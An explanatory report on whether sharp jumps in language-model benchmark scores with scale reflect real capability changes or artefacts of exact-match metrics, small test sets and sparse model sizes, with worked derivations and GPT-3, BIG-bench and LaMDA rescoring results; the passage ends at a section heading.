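# Sharp performance jumps as language models scale: real change or effect of measurement?

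## The recorded jumps and the two explanations

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers who had trained such models in several sizes found that, on some tasks, every small model scored near chance or near zero, while one of the largest scored far better. Over the same range of sizes, the models' average prediction error fell gradually, along a curve that fits a simple formula. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called the abilities that showed sharp jumps in score "emergent", and the term remained in use.

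Researchers agree that the curves show sharp jumps, but they disagree about the cause. The large models may have changed abruptly in what they could do, or models may have been improving steadily in ways the tests did not detect. The question is still open. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook treatment from October 2026, describes the suddenness as contested.

### Tokens, loss, metrics and seeds

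A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, the OpenAI model that supplied the best-known jump, gives an average of about 0.7 words per token for that model. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the tokens that do come next.

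Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually followed. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. The exponential of the loss is called the perplexity, and lower is better for both. In this example the perplexity is 4, which means the model's uncertainty is equal to that of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

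Scale means how much went into the training, whether one counts parameters, tokens of text or total computation in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Loss depends on scale in a strikingly regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it falls as a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in computation, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. In its basic form such a scaling law reads

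$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where *C* is the scale, *L*<sub>∞</sub> is a floor that no amount of scale gets below, *A* is a constant and *α* says how fast the excess over the floor shrinks. The exponent is small. With an illustrative *α* of 0.05, doubling the computation removes about 3.4% of the excess loss, and multiplying it by a thousand removes a little under 30%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, cautions that the slope differs between experimental regimes, so the law is a local empirical fit and no theorem. Still, within a family of similar models it works well enough that a developer can forecast the loss of a large model from a few small ones.

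People use models for tasks such as addition and translation, so researchers also test them on questions and score the outputs with a rule called a metric. Exact match gives full credit if the whole answer is right and none otherwise. Multiple-choice accuracy gives full credit only if the model ranks the right option highest. Neither metric measures how close a wrong answer came. A continuous metric does, and it changes only slightly when the model's probabilities change slightly. One example is the Brier score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) writes it as the squared gap between the model's probability and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), summed over the options and averaged over the questions. If a model raises its probability for the right answer to a two-option question from 0.49 to 0.51, accuracy on that question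 rises from 0 to 1, while the Brier score falls only from 0.52 to 0.48.

The last term is the seed, the number that fixes a network's random starting parameter values and the random order of its training text. Changing only the seed produces a different network, usually with much the same loss but not always with the same skills. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that published scaling curves mostly show a single run at each size. They add that keeping the same seed across sizes does not help, because a seed's starting values for a small network have no meaningful relation to its starting values for a large one.

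### Three-digit addition

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, all on 300 billion tokens, and gave each model the same 2,000 random sums. Each prompt contained fifty solved examples followed by the question. This method, called few-shot prompting, doesn't change the model's parameters. Only an exactly correct answer counted. The table compares the results with the same models' few-shot scores on adding two-digit numbers and on recovering a word from its rotated letters ("lyinevitab" for "inevitably"). The scores come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, and the training computation figures come from Wei and colleagues.

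| Parameters | Training FLOP | Three-digit addition | Two-digit addition | Rotated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.15% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.45% | 4.1% | 9.3% |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.30% | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 0.55% | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 0.75% | 8.9% | 16.7% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.90% | 11.9% | 21.9% |
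| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 8.4% | 55.5% | 27.7% |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 80.4% | 100% | 37.9% |

Current models do such sums easily, but the column matters because it started the argument. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, made it their leading example of what they called abrupt specific capability scaling. Accuracy was under 1% for small models, 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Memorisation is an unlikely cause. OpenAI searched the training data for the 2,000 test sums and found only 17, and the wrong answers often showed slips such as a forgotten carry, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation.

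In the other two columns, accuracy on two-digit sums is already climbing at 2.7 billion parameters, and accuracy on rotated words climbs at every size, even though each word is also scored as either right or wrong. So an all-or-nothing score does not by itself produce a flat line followed by a sharp rise. The rows are also unevenly spaced. Each of the first six steps multiplies the number of parameters by less than three, while the last multiplies it by more than thirteen. We cannot tell from these eight numbers whether accuracy climbed evenly across that last gap or jumped somewhere inside it.

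Ganguli and colleagues gave two more cases. Gopher, a model family from DeepMind, scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing earns 25%. The largest Gopher model, with 280 billion parameters, scored 60%. In a family of Google models that write short programs, the share of programs that solved the set problem rose from 6% to 13% when the size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous two orders of magnitude. To explain how such jumps could occur while the loss falls smoothly, Ganguli and colleagues compared them to daily weather, which is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of everything the model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely changes. This shows that the two observations are compatible, but not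 why performance on a particular task changes when it does, which Ganguli and colleagues concede is unclear.

### The 2022 catalogue

Wei and colleagues gathered dozens of such cases and defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. They wrote that on a graph of score against scale, performance stays near random up to a critical threshold and then rises to well above random, which they compared to a phase transition in physics. Most later work uses their definition.

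Their list records, for each task, the smallest model that did better than chance. For methods that help a model along, such as having it write out its intermediate steps, it records the smallest model that the method helped. A selection:

| Task | Model family | Parameters | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA (Google) | 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
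| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher (DeepMind) | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Word problems in mathematics, with steps written out | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
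| Word in Context (is a word used in the same sense twice?) | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The computation in the last row is about 28,000 times that in the first, so the jumps did not all occur at one model size. Each figure is also an upper bound on the computation at which the score began to rise. For example, the next smaller Gopher model in the catalogue has 7.1 billion parameters and used about one-fortieth of the computation, so Gopher's TruthfulQA score could have begun to rise anywhere between the two.

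Wei and colleagues point out that the scale at which an ability first appears is not a fixed property of the ability. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, even though it was trained with less computation than either. They suggest better data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

GPT-3 stayed at chance on Word in Context at every size when given one solved example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design was the problem and proposed training a model that processes text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which processes text in one direction as GPT-3 does. PaLM rose above chance at 540 billion parameters, so the task had not required the change in design.

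Most of the catalogue's examples come from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks that Srivastava and colleagues released in 2022. Two members of Wei's team went through 210 of the tasks by hand. They labelled 67 as emergent (25 with GPT-3 or LaMDA, 42 only with PaLM) and 58 as smoothly improving. No model beat chance on another 45. The remaining 40 fit none of these groups. On 27 of them, the models beat chance but larger ones did no better than small ones, and on five the larger models did worse. No type of task stood out. Arithmetic, the original example, had a relatively low share of emergent tasks. The team acknowledged that the labelling involved judgement, since someone has to decide what counts as "near random".

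In the same paper, Wei and colleagues raised the objection that would later dominate the debate, that scoring long answers by exact match may disguise many small improvements as one jump. To check, they took six emergent BIG-bench tasks and plotted the LaMDA models' loss on the correct answers next to the usual score. On all six, the loss improved at sizes where the score was still flat, so the small models were getting better even though the score didn't show it. But on the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss curve bent where the score took off, and partial-credit metrics, tried on three such tasks, still showed the jump. Wei and colleagues concluded that the choice of metric was at best an incomplete explanation.

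### Putting a number on a jump

BIG-bench came with two measures meant to replace judgement by eye, "linearity" and "breakthroughness". Line up a family's models from smallest to largest, call their scores *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, and let *z*ᵢ be the step from one score to the next. Both measures start from the overall improvement

$$I = \mathrm{sign}(\arg\max_i y_i - \arg\min_i y_i)\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)$$

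which is the distance between the best and worst scores, counted as negative if the worst score came from the larger model. They then divide it by a typical step:

$$\text{linearity} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}(z_i^2)}} \qquad \text{breakthroughness} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\mathrm{median}(z_i^2)}}$$

One huge step inflates the mean of the squares but not the median, so a curve that is flat and then jumps gets low linearity and high breakthroughness. For a curve that rises in equal steps, both measures equal the number of steps, which is 7 for eight models. In the GPT-3 table, the rotated-word scores rise almost evenly, with a linearity of 6.1 and a breakthroughness of 7.2. Three-digit addition has a linearity of 2.9 and a breakthroughness of 321.

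The breakthroughness of 321 is less exact than it looks. The middle step in the addition column is 0.25 percentage points, or five sums out of 2,000. If it had been three sums, breakthroughness would have been 535. When a family has few models, breakthroughness can be low despite a large jump. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) give the example of four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90%, where breakthroughness is only 8.5 although the last step is 70 points. Both formulas use model sizes only to put the scores in order. They count a thirteenfold gap in size as one step, just like a twofold gap, so leaving out intermediate models can make a curve look more like a breakthrough.

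*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) applied both measures to OPT, a family of models from Meta, and reported that the researchers also had to inspect the curves because the measures were not enough. They identified 12 linear tasks and 6 breakthrough tasks. These labels only partly agree with those of Wei and colleagues. Three of the twelve linear tasks (common misconceptions, a set of psychology stories, and spotting figures of speech) are on Wei's emergent list, and two of the six breakthrough tasks (human organs, and what a speaker implies) are on Wei's smooth list. Both sets of labels may be right, since the model families differed. If so, it makes little sense to call a task emergent without naming the models.

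### Sharp is one thing, unforeseeable another

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) is the main challenge to the idea of emergent abilities. It identifies two properties that the literature had attributed to them: sharpness, meaning that an ability goes from absent to present almost instantly, and unpredictability, meaning that nobody could foresee the scale at which this would happen. The two properties are often discussed together, but they are logically independent.

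A jump in performance can be both sharp and predictable. For example, an artificial metric could give a model 1 if its pretraining loss is below 2.0 and 0 otherwise. Plotted against scale, the score would jump straight from 0 to 1, but anyone who had fitted a scaling law to the small models could predict roughly which model would be the first to pass.

Performance can also be hard to predict without a sharp jump, since a score may drift, fall or level off slowly in ways that are hard to forecast. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) observes that BIG-bench tasks follow so many different kinds of trend that forecasts in the style of scaling laws become unreliable for them as a group. Other surprises involve no scaling curve. GPT-3 could solve harder problems if a prompt led it to write out its reasoning, but people discovered this only several months after the model had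 gone into wide public use.

According to Wei's definition, if small models lack an ability and large ones have it, one cannot predict the ability by simply extrapolating the small models' performance. This is true if the forecast extends the trend in the score itself, since a flat trend predicts no improvement. But some other quantity measured on the small models, such as the probability they give to the right answer, might still have predicted the ability.

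The word "emergence" is also confusing because it already had a settled meaning in other fields. Physicists call the properties of a fluid emergent because they can describe and predict pressure and flow without tracking individual molecules. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, insist on this older sense, in which emergence requires a new, more compact description that still predicts the system, but not an abrupt change. On their account, a test score alone cannot show emergence, whether it rises suddenly or gradually, and researchers would have to find the compact description inside the network. The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks neural networks do have emergent properties in a sense shared with physics and biology, and that people arguing over metrics miss this. Either view could be right, but neither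 affects whether the curve for three-digit addition is sharp or could have been predicted. The rest of this report uses "emergent" only in Wei's sense.

### Two explanations, taken apart

Under the measurement explanation, the models improved steadily, but something about the testing made the improvement look sudden. At least four aspects of the testing could have had this effect, and they require different remedies.

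The most discussed explanation is the metric. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model can get much better at single digits before it gets many whole sums right.

The number of test questions matters too. A model that solves 0.75% of sums on average will score zero on a 100-sum test nearly half the time. OpenAI's test had 2,000 sums, enough to detect such rates. Many BIG-bench tasks have far fewer questions. One of the six emergent tasks that Wei and colleagues examined closely has 32, so a single lucky guess adds about three percentage points to the score.

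Testing few models can also create the appearance of a sharp jump. When each model is thirteen times the size of the next smaller one, a gradual rise over one order of magnitude looks sudden. Training only one model at each size can have the same effect if a small model gets an unlucky random seed and the next larger one gets a lucky seed.

Finally, the prompt and the answer format can hide a skill the model already has. GPT-3's largest model solved 34% of three-digit sums with no solved example in the prompt, 66% with one and 80% with fifty. The 13-billion-parameter model did better with one example (15%) than with fifty (8%), so which prompt works better also depends on the size of the model. The answer format can matter as much. Zhao and colleagues note that a good MMLU score requires both knowing the subject and answering in the required form, so a model that knows the subject but can't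 answer in that form will appear to know nothing.

The fundamental explanation is that the curves are sharp because something in the models changed abruptly. This explanation, too, covers several claims, which people on both sides tend to treat as one.

The boldest claim is that there is a true discontinuity in scale. If models were trained at every size between 13 and 175 billion parameters, performance would still jump at some particular size under any sensible scoring method. One argument for expecting such thresholds is that a problem requiring a certain number of steps, each depending on the one before, may need a network with at least about that many layers. A shallower network would then fail however long it trained. But a limit on what a network can represent does not by itself show that the measured performance of trained networks will jump at a particular size.

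A different claim is that the network's way of computing answers changes abruptly. For example, a model might at first answer a new sum by matching it to similar text, then, over a short stretch of training or a small increase in scale, acquire a working procedure for carrying digits. This could happen even if no graph of scores against size showed a break, for instance because different runs acquire the procedure at different sizes. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) defends a view of this kind, in which capabilities arrive abruptly and partly by chance while the loss keeps falling smoothly.

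The most practically important claim is that no measurement of the smaller models could have revealed what the larger ones would do. It does not follow from either of the other claims. Water boils abruptly but at a known temperature, and a gradual change could go unforeseen if nobody could tell from the small models when it would begin. For anyone worried that a dangerous skill could appear without warning in the next large model, testing this claim matters more than determining the shape of the curve.

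Both explanations can be true. One may fit multiple-choice exams and the other arithmetic, and both may contribute to the steepness of a single curve. But they predict different results from the same experiments. The measurement column in the table assumes that the experiment removes the flaw that caused the jump. For example, adding test questions won't remove a jump caused by a bad prompt.

| If researchers… | Measurement explanation predicts | Fundamental explanation predicts |
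|---|---|---|
| change the metric to a continuous one | The jump turns into steady improvement that begins well below the old threshold. | A break remains at about the same scale under any metric that tracks the skill. |
| add test questions | Scores that looked like chance turn out to be slightly above it and rising with size. | Models below the threshold stay at chance, however many questions they get. |
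| train many seeds at each size | Continuous scores form one cluster at each size, and the cluster moves up gradually. | With a fixed threshold, all runs jump at the same size. With an abrupt change in computation that depends partly on luck, runs near the jump split into two clusters, those with the skill and those without. |
| plot scores against pretraining loss | Continuous scores improve steadily as loss falls, with no special value of the loss. | Scores stay at chance until the loss reaches a critical value, then rise. If size itself sets the threshold, models with equal loss but different sizes score differently. |
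| inspect the network | Small models already contain a weak version of the mechanism that large ones use, and it strengthens gradually. | The mechanism is missing below the threshold and forms within a short span of training or scale; disabling it removes the skill. |
| forecast from small models | With a fine enough measure, small models give a good forecast of the large model's score, steep part included. | If smaller models could not have revealed the change, forecasts fail until the data include models at or near the threshold. If only the score or the computation is abrupt, a forecast may still succeed. |

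## How a scoring rule can turn steady improvement into a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues gave the best-known version of the measurement explanation, a derivation of about four lines. It assumes that predictions improve smoothly as models grow, and shows that a test score can still stay near zero and then climb.

### From the loss on a token to a whole answer

Take a family of models that differ only in their number of parameters, *N*, and suppose that their loss on each token of the correct answer falls as a power law:

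$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here *N*<sub>0</sub> is the size at which the loss equals 1, and *α* is positive. Unlike the scaling law for ordinary text, this one has no floor. That is reasonable for arithmetic, because a sum has only one right answer. Ordinary text can continue in many ways, so even a perfect model would still have some loss. Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration, and any other smooth decline would work.

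Since the loss on a token is −ln *p*, the probability of the right token is

$$p = e^{-L(N)}$$

This is the model's chance of producing the right token if it draws its output at random from its own probabilities. Now suppose that the answer has *n* tokens, and that the model gets each one right with probability *p* regardless of the others. Then

$$\text{exact match} = p^{\,n} = e^{-nL(N)} \qquad\qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} = n(1-p)$$

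The second quantity is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues call token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one.

Suppose the error per token starts at 0.4 and halves with each tenfold increase in model size, and the answer is ten tokens long.

| Relative size | Error per token | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
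|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 11% | 2 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 35% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.5 |

In the last two columns, which cover the same four models, the number of wrong tokens halves at every step, while exact match rises about eighteenfold at the first step and less than twofold at the last. Someone who saw only the exact-match column would probably conclude that the smallest model cannot do the task, although it gets 60% of the tokens right.

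### Small tests round small scores down to zero

The smallest model in the table does solve some problems, about one in 165. On a 100-question test, its chance of solving none is

$$(1 - 0.006)^{100} \approx 0.55$$

So the tester will more often than not record a score of exactly zero, and the curve will seem to start at zero. On a test of 32 questions, like the BIG-bench task mentioned earlier, the chance of a zero is 82%. A tester who wants to be 95% sure of seeing at least one correct answer needs about 500 questions.

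The number of questions needed grows very quickly for weaker models. A model with an error rate of 0.8 per token would get all ten tokens right about once in ten million attempts, so the tester would need some 30 million questions. Counting wrong tokens takes far fewer questions. A hundred ten-token answers contain a thousand tokens, enough to estimate an error rate of 0.4 to within about three percentage points. Small tests are therefore a bigger problem under exact match than under a count of wrong tokens, as Schaeffer and colleagues note.

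### The cutoff in multiple choice

Many multiple-choice questions need only one token, so compounding over a long answer cannot explain a flat score on them. Their scoring rule has a cutoff instead. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation. The tester takes the probability that the model gives to each option, ignores everything else the model might have written, and rescales the options' probabilities to sum to 1. The tester then marks the model correct only if the right option has the largest share.

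If a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4, its accuracy score depends on how it divides the other 0.6. It scores 1 if the three wrong options get 0.2 each, but 0 if one of them gets all 0.6. Models can therefore become more confident in the right answer over a wide range of sizes without scoring any higher, because one wrong option is still more probable. The Brier score has no cutoff, but it also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options.

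On a single question, then, the score really does jump. A test averages over many questions, and *From Approximation to Emergence* writes the result as

$$A_s = P(Z_s > \tau)$$

where *Z*<sub>s</sub> is some quantity that changes smoothly with the scale *s*, and *τ* is the cutoff. In multiple choice, *Z* would be the right option's lead over the best wrong one, and *τ* would be zero. The average is steep if most questions cross the cutoff at about the same scale, and gradual if the crossings are spread over several orders of magnitude. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jumps grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. (The athlete has to be fairly consistent for this to work. If the jumps varied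 by half a metre from one attempt to the next, the chance would creep up.)

Small models score at chance on these tests, which suggests that their leads are close to random. Suppose that the leads on a two-option test are normally distributed, and that the average lead starts at 0.05 standard deviations and doubles with each tenfold increase in model size until it reaches 1.6. The six models would then score 52, 54, 58, 66, 79 and 95%. With 32 questions, the standard error near chance is about nine points, so the first three models would look as if they were guessing.

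### Length moves the curve and the exponent sets its slope

It is common to say that longer answers make the jump sharper. If one plots exact match against *p*, they do. The slope is *np*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, as Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, point out, and near *p* = 1 that is about *n*. But charts of emergent abilities usually plot the score against the logarithm of scale, and there the algebra comes out differently:

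$$nL(N) = \left(\frac{n^{1/\alpha}N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Making the answer *n* times longer has the same effect as multiplying *N*<sub>0</sub> by *n*<sup>1/α</sup>. The curve moves to the right and keeps its shape. This is nearly true of the worked example, where the four models score 60, 80, 90 and 95% on a one-token answer. If the error keeps halving for three more tenfold increases in size, the ten-token score rises from 60% to 78, 88 and 94%, which is almost the same sequence at a thousand times the size. In an interview about his work with Schaeffer and a third researcher, Brando Miranda said that the curve already bends when the answer is one token long. Improvement on short answers tends to look gradual because the flat part of the curve lies at model sizes smaller than any tested.

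The exponent *α* determines how steep the curve is. To go from 1% to 80% exact match, a model family has to cut its total loss on the answer by a factor of about 21, which requires a model 21<sup>1/α</sup> times larger. That is 21 times larger if *α* is 1, about 24,000 times if it is 0.3 (roughly the exponent in the worked example), and about 10<sup>26</sup> times if it is 0.05, which is in the range that scaling laws for ordinary text give. So the derivation produces a sharp jump only if the loss on the answers falls much faster than the loss on text in general.

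There is some support for the general shape. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and found that

$$-\ln(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

describes their scores on twelve benchmarks well, where *C* is the training computation and *A* is a constant for each benchmark. This is the form that the derivation predicts, although they chose it because it fitted and offer no mechanism. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled accuracy so that chance counts as zero. When they tested the formula's forecasts, they fitted it only to models scoring at least five points above chance, so those forecasts say little about the flat part of a curve.

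GPT-3's three-digit addition scores do not follow this form. Taking the negative logarithm of the score undoes the compounding, but the bend remains. The result falls only from 6.5 at 125 million parameters to 4.7 at 6.7 billion, then drops to 2.5 at 13 billion and 0.2 at 175 billion. A power law fitted to the six smallest models predicts scores of about 1% and 3% for the two largest, but OpenAI measured 8.4% and 80.4%.

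Compounding combined with a single power law is not enough to explain the best-known jump, but the measurement explanation could still be right. The product formula describes a model that draws its tokens at random. A tester who always takes the most probable token adds a cutoff at every token, much like the one in multiple choice. Some of the small models' few correct sums may also have been lucky guesses (the smallest model got three out of 2,000).

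### Where the assumptions give way

Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that the tokens of an answer are not independent. This matters less than it seems to for exact match. Zhao and Ren define *q* as the chance of getting a step right given that all the earlier steps were right. The chain rule of probability gives *q*<sup>r</sup> for *r* steps without assuming independence. If *q* varies from step to step, the result is the product of the different values.

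Dependence does affect the count of wrong tokens. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and gave them all the numbers and instructions. When the researchers planted errors in a model's earlier answers, it made more errors later, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reason at length before answering were not affected. These later errors increase the number of wrong tokens but cannot lower exact match, because the first error already makes the whole answer wrong. The researchers also found that accuracy had fallen by the hundredth turn even when every earlier answer was correct. This decline does lower exact match, because *q* shrinks as the task goes on.

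The formula can be very inaccurate when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability 0.99 on half the questions and 0.61 on the other half. The average is 0.80, from which the formula predicts a ten-token exact-match rate of 11%. The true rate is 46%, nearly all of it from the easy half. A test that mixes easy and hard questions should therefore show a more gradual rise than the formula predicts from the average error.

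Tokens within an answer also differ in how prone they are to error. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that errors concentrate on a small number of key tokens, perhaps 5 to 10% of a text, and that the exponent in the product should be close to the number of key tokens. They synthesize other people's results and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the number of key tokens and the error rates for key and other tokens together on one benchmark.

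A larger problem is that scaling laws describe the loss on pretraining text, while the derivation needs the loss on the task itself. Ganguli and colleagues' comparison with the weather implies that a smooth pretraining loss does not guarantee a smooth loss on three-digit sums. Even the average loss over the tokens of a single answer can mislead. If a model is certain of 999 tokens in a 1,000-token answer and gives the remaining one a probability of 1%, its average loss is very low, at 0.005, but it will get the whole answer right only one time in a hundred. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a wide class of language models. If such a model can copy some endless pattern of bits with certainty at every length, there are other strings that it copies wrongly even though its average loss on them approaches zero.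 The paper's test case was a row of zeros with a single 1 at the end.

The last limitation is that the derivation cannot explain a true discontinuity as models scale, because *p*<sup>n</sup> is a smooth function of *p*. In the worked example, models at two and five times the smallest size would score 2% and 6%, which fills in the gap between 0.6% and 11%. A scoring rule of this kind can make a gradual change steep, and a wide spacing between models can make it look instantaneous. If *p* itself jumped at some size, both exact match and the number of wrong tokens would jump with it. The derivation assumes that *p* changes smoothly with scale, so it is not evidence that *p* does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp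 transitions in continuous metrics.

### When only the right answer is any use

Some critics accept the algebra but deny that it makes the jumps any less real. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei gives the example of 15 + 23, where the user wants only 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei thinks that we learn little about whether a model can add by giving 37 partial credit, and that any scale for awarding such credit would be arbitrary. On this view, exact match is the right metric for many tasks, and a jump in exact match is a jump in what people care about. Barak's essay on Windows on Theory makes a similar case for reasoning. A model working through a long problem has to get a series of steps right, and one mistake can make all the later steps wrong.

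Partial credit is less arbitrary for some tasks than Wei's example suggests. Miranda answered in the interview that examiners give marks to a pupil who forgets to carry a one, because a single slip does not show that the pupil cannot do arithmetic. Communications of the ACM's *Is It Possible to Truly Understand Performance in LLMs?* describes an excellent summary with one factual error, which many readers would still find useful. But a program that is almost right may not run at all, and for tasks like that Wei seems to me correct about what users should measure.

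It doesn't follow that the model changed abruptly. Sinha and colleagues turn the product formula round to ask how many steps a model can complete with a given chance of success, *s*:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps, and at 99.9%, almost 700. On a 500-step job, the model with 99% accuracy succeeds less than 1% of the time, while the one with 99.9% succeeds about 61% of the time. A gradual improvement of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step has turned a useless model into a useful one for that job. Anyone who had measured accuracy per step and followed its trend could have predicted the jump.

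It is harder to say whether people can make such forecasts in practice. Barak points out that we often don't know how to break a real task into steps until someone has solved it. In that case, we might not know which new tasks a larger model will be able to do, even if we could predict its loss exactly. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), the computer scientist Tianshi Li made the related complaint that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when.

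The product formula also magnifies errors in the forecast. Suppose a researcher extrapolates from small models and expects a per-token accuracy of 0.95 at the next size, give or take 0.02. For a ten-token answer, exact match could be from 48% to 74%, which is still a useful prediction. For a hundred-token answer, the range is from 0.07% to about 5%, a factor of nearly 70. Wei agrees that a smooth substitute would be very valuable if it could predict exact match in larger models, but at the time of writing had seen no substantial evidence that any could.

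## Testing the same models again with other scores, prompts and formats

The derivation shows that a scoring rule could have produced the recorded jumps, but not that it did. The most direct check is to retest existing models and change only the test. Because the models' parameters stay the same, a jump that disappears must have depended at least partly on the test.

### GPT-3's arithmetic under a gentler score

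Schaeffer and colleagues first tested arithmetic in the GPT-3 family, because it was a prominent case and OpenAI let outsiders query the models. In March 2023 the models came in four sizes: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The family included InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Each model multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. The researchers scored the same answers in two ways.

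Under exact match, scores on the longer answers stayed near zero and then rose sharply, as in the published curves. Under token edit distance, scores on the same answers improved gradually from one model to the next. The distance grew roughly in proportion to answer length, as the formula for the expected number of wrong tokens predicts.

Next they went back to exact match and added more problems. All four models, even the smallest, scored above chance on both tasks. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, which again matches the derivation. So the flat part of these curves came at least partly from tests with too few problems to detect rare successes.

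However, a smooth curve through only four models cannot rule out a sharp jump between the two largest, which have 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The well-known rise in three-digit addition performance lies within that 26-fold gap.

Edit distance may also not measure skill at arithmetic. If each digit is a token and the right answer is 1000, an answer of 999 needs four edits and an answer of 9000 needs only one. A small model could also reduce its distance just by learning to give numbers of about the right length. Some of the gradual improvement could therefore come from models learning what an answer looks like before they learn to add.

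### Which metrics the jumps came from

Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM were private at the time, so for other model families Schaeffer and colleagues had to use published BIG-bench results. They calculated breakthroughness, a score that can suggest a jump but not confirm one, for combinations of task, metric and model family. They found possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. They also used a list of jumps that Wei had labelled by hand. Those jumps appeared under four metrics, and two of the metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of them.

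They argue that a jump caused by the model should appear under every reasonable metric. That is fair, but the counts are weaker evidence than they look. Several of the 39 metrics have names like "gender minority stereotype score", which suggests that they apply to only one or two tasks, so there were few chances to see a jump under them. And if most BIG-bench tasks are scored by exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, most jumps would appear under those two metrics whatever the cause.

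Rescoring one set of outputs avoids this problem. Outputs from Google's LaMDA models were available through BIG-bench, so the researchers picked tasks on which LaMDA's performance jumped under multiple-choice accuracy and rescored the outputs with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared. The researchers could not do the same for PaLM, the only model family to show a jump on most of the tasks that Wei's team had labelled emergent, so many of those tasks went unchecked.

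Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that some claimed jumps are due to chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families. They estimate that this gives around a million combinations, but the product is about 88,000, and many metrics do not apply to most tasks. With that many curves, some will still jump by chance. On a two-option test with 32 questions, a model that only guesses will get at least 22 right about once in forty attempts. Chance can't explain GPT-3's addition results, where the largest model solved 80% of 2,000 sums.

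### Jumps made to order

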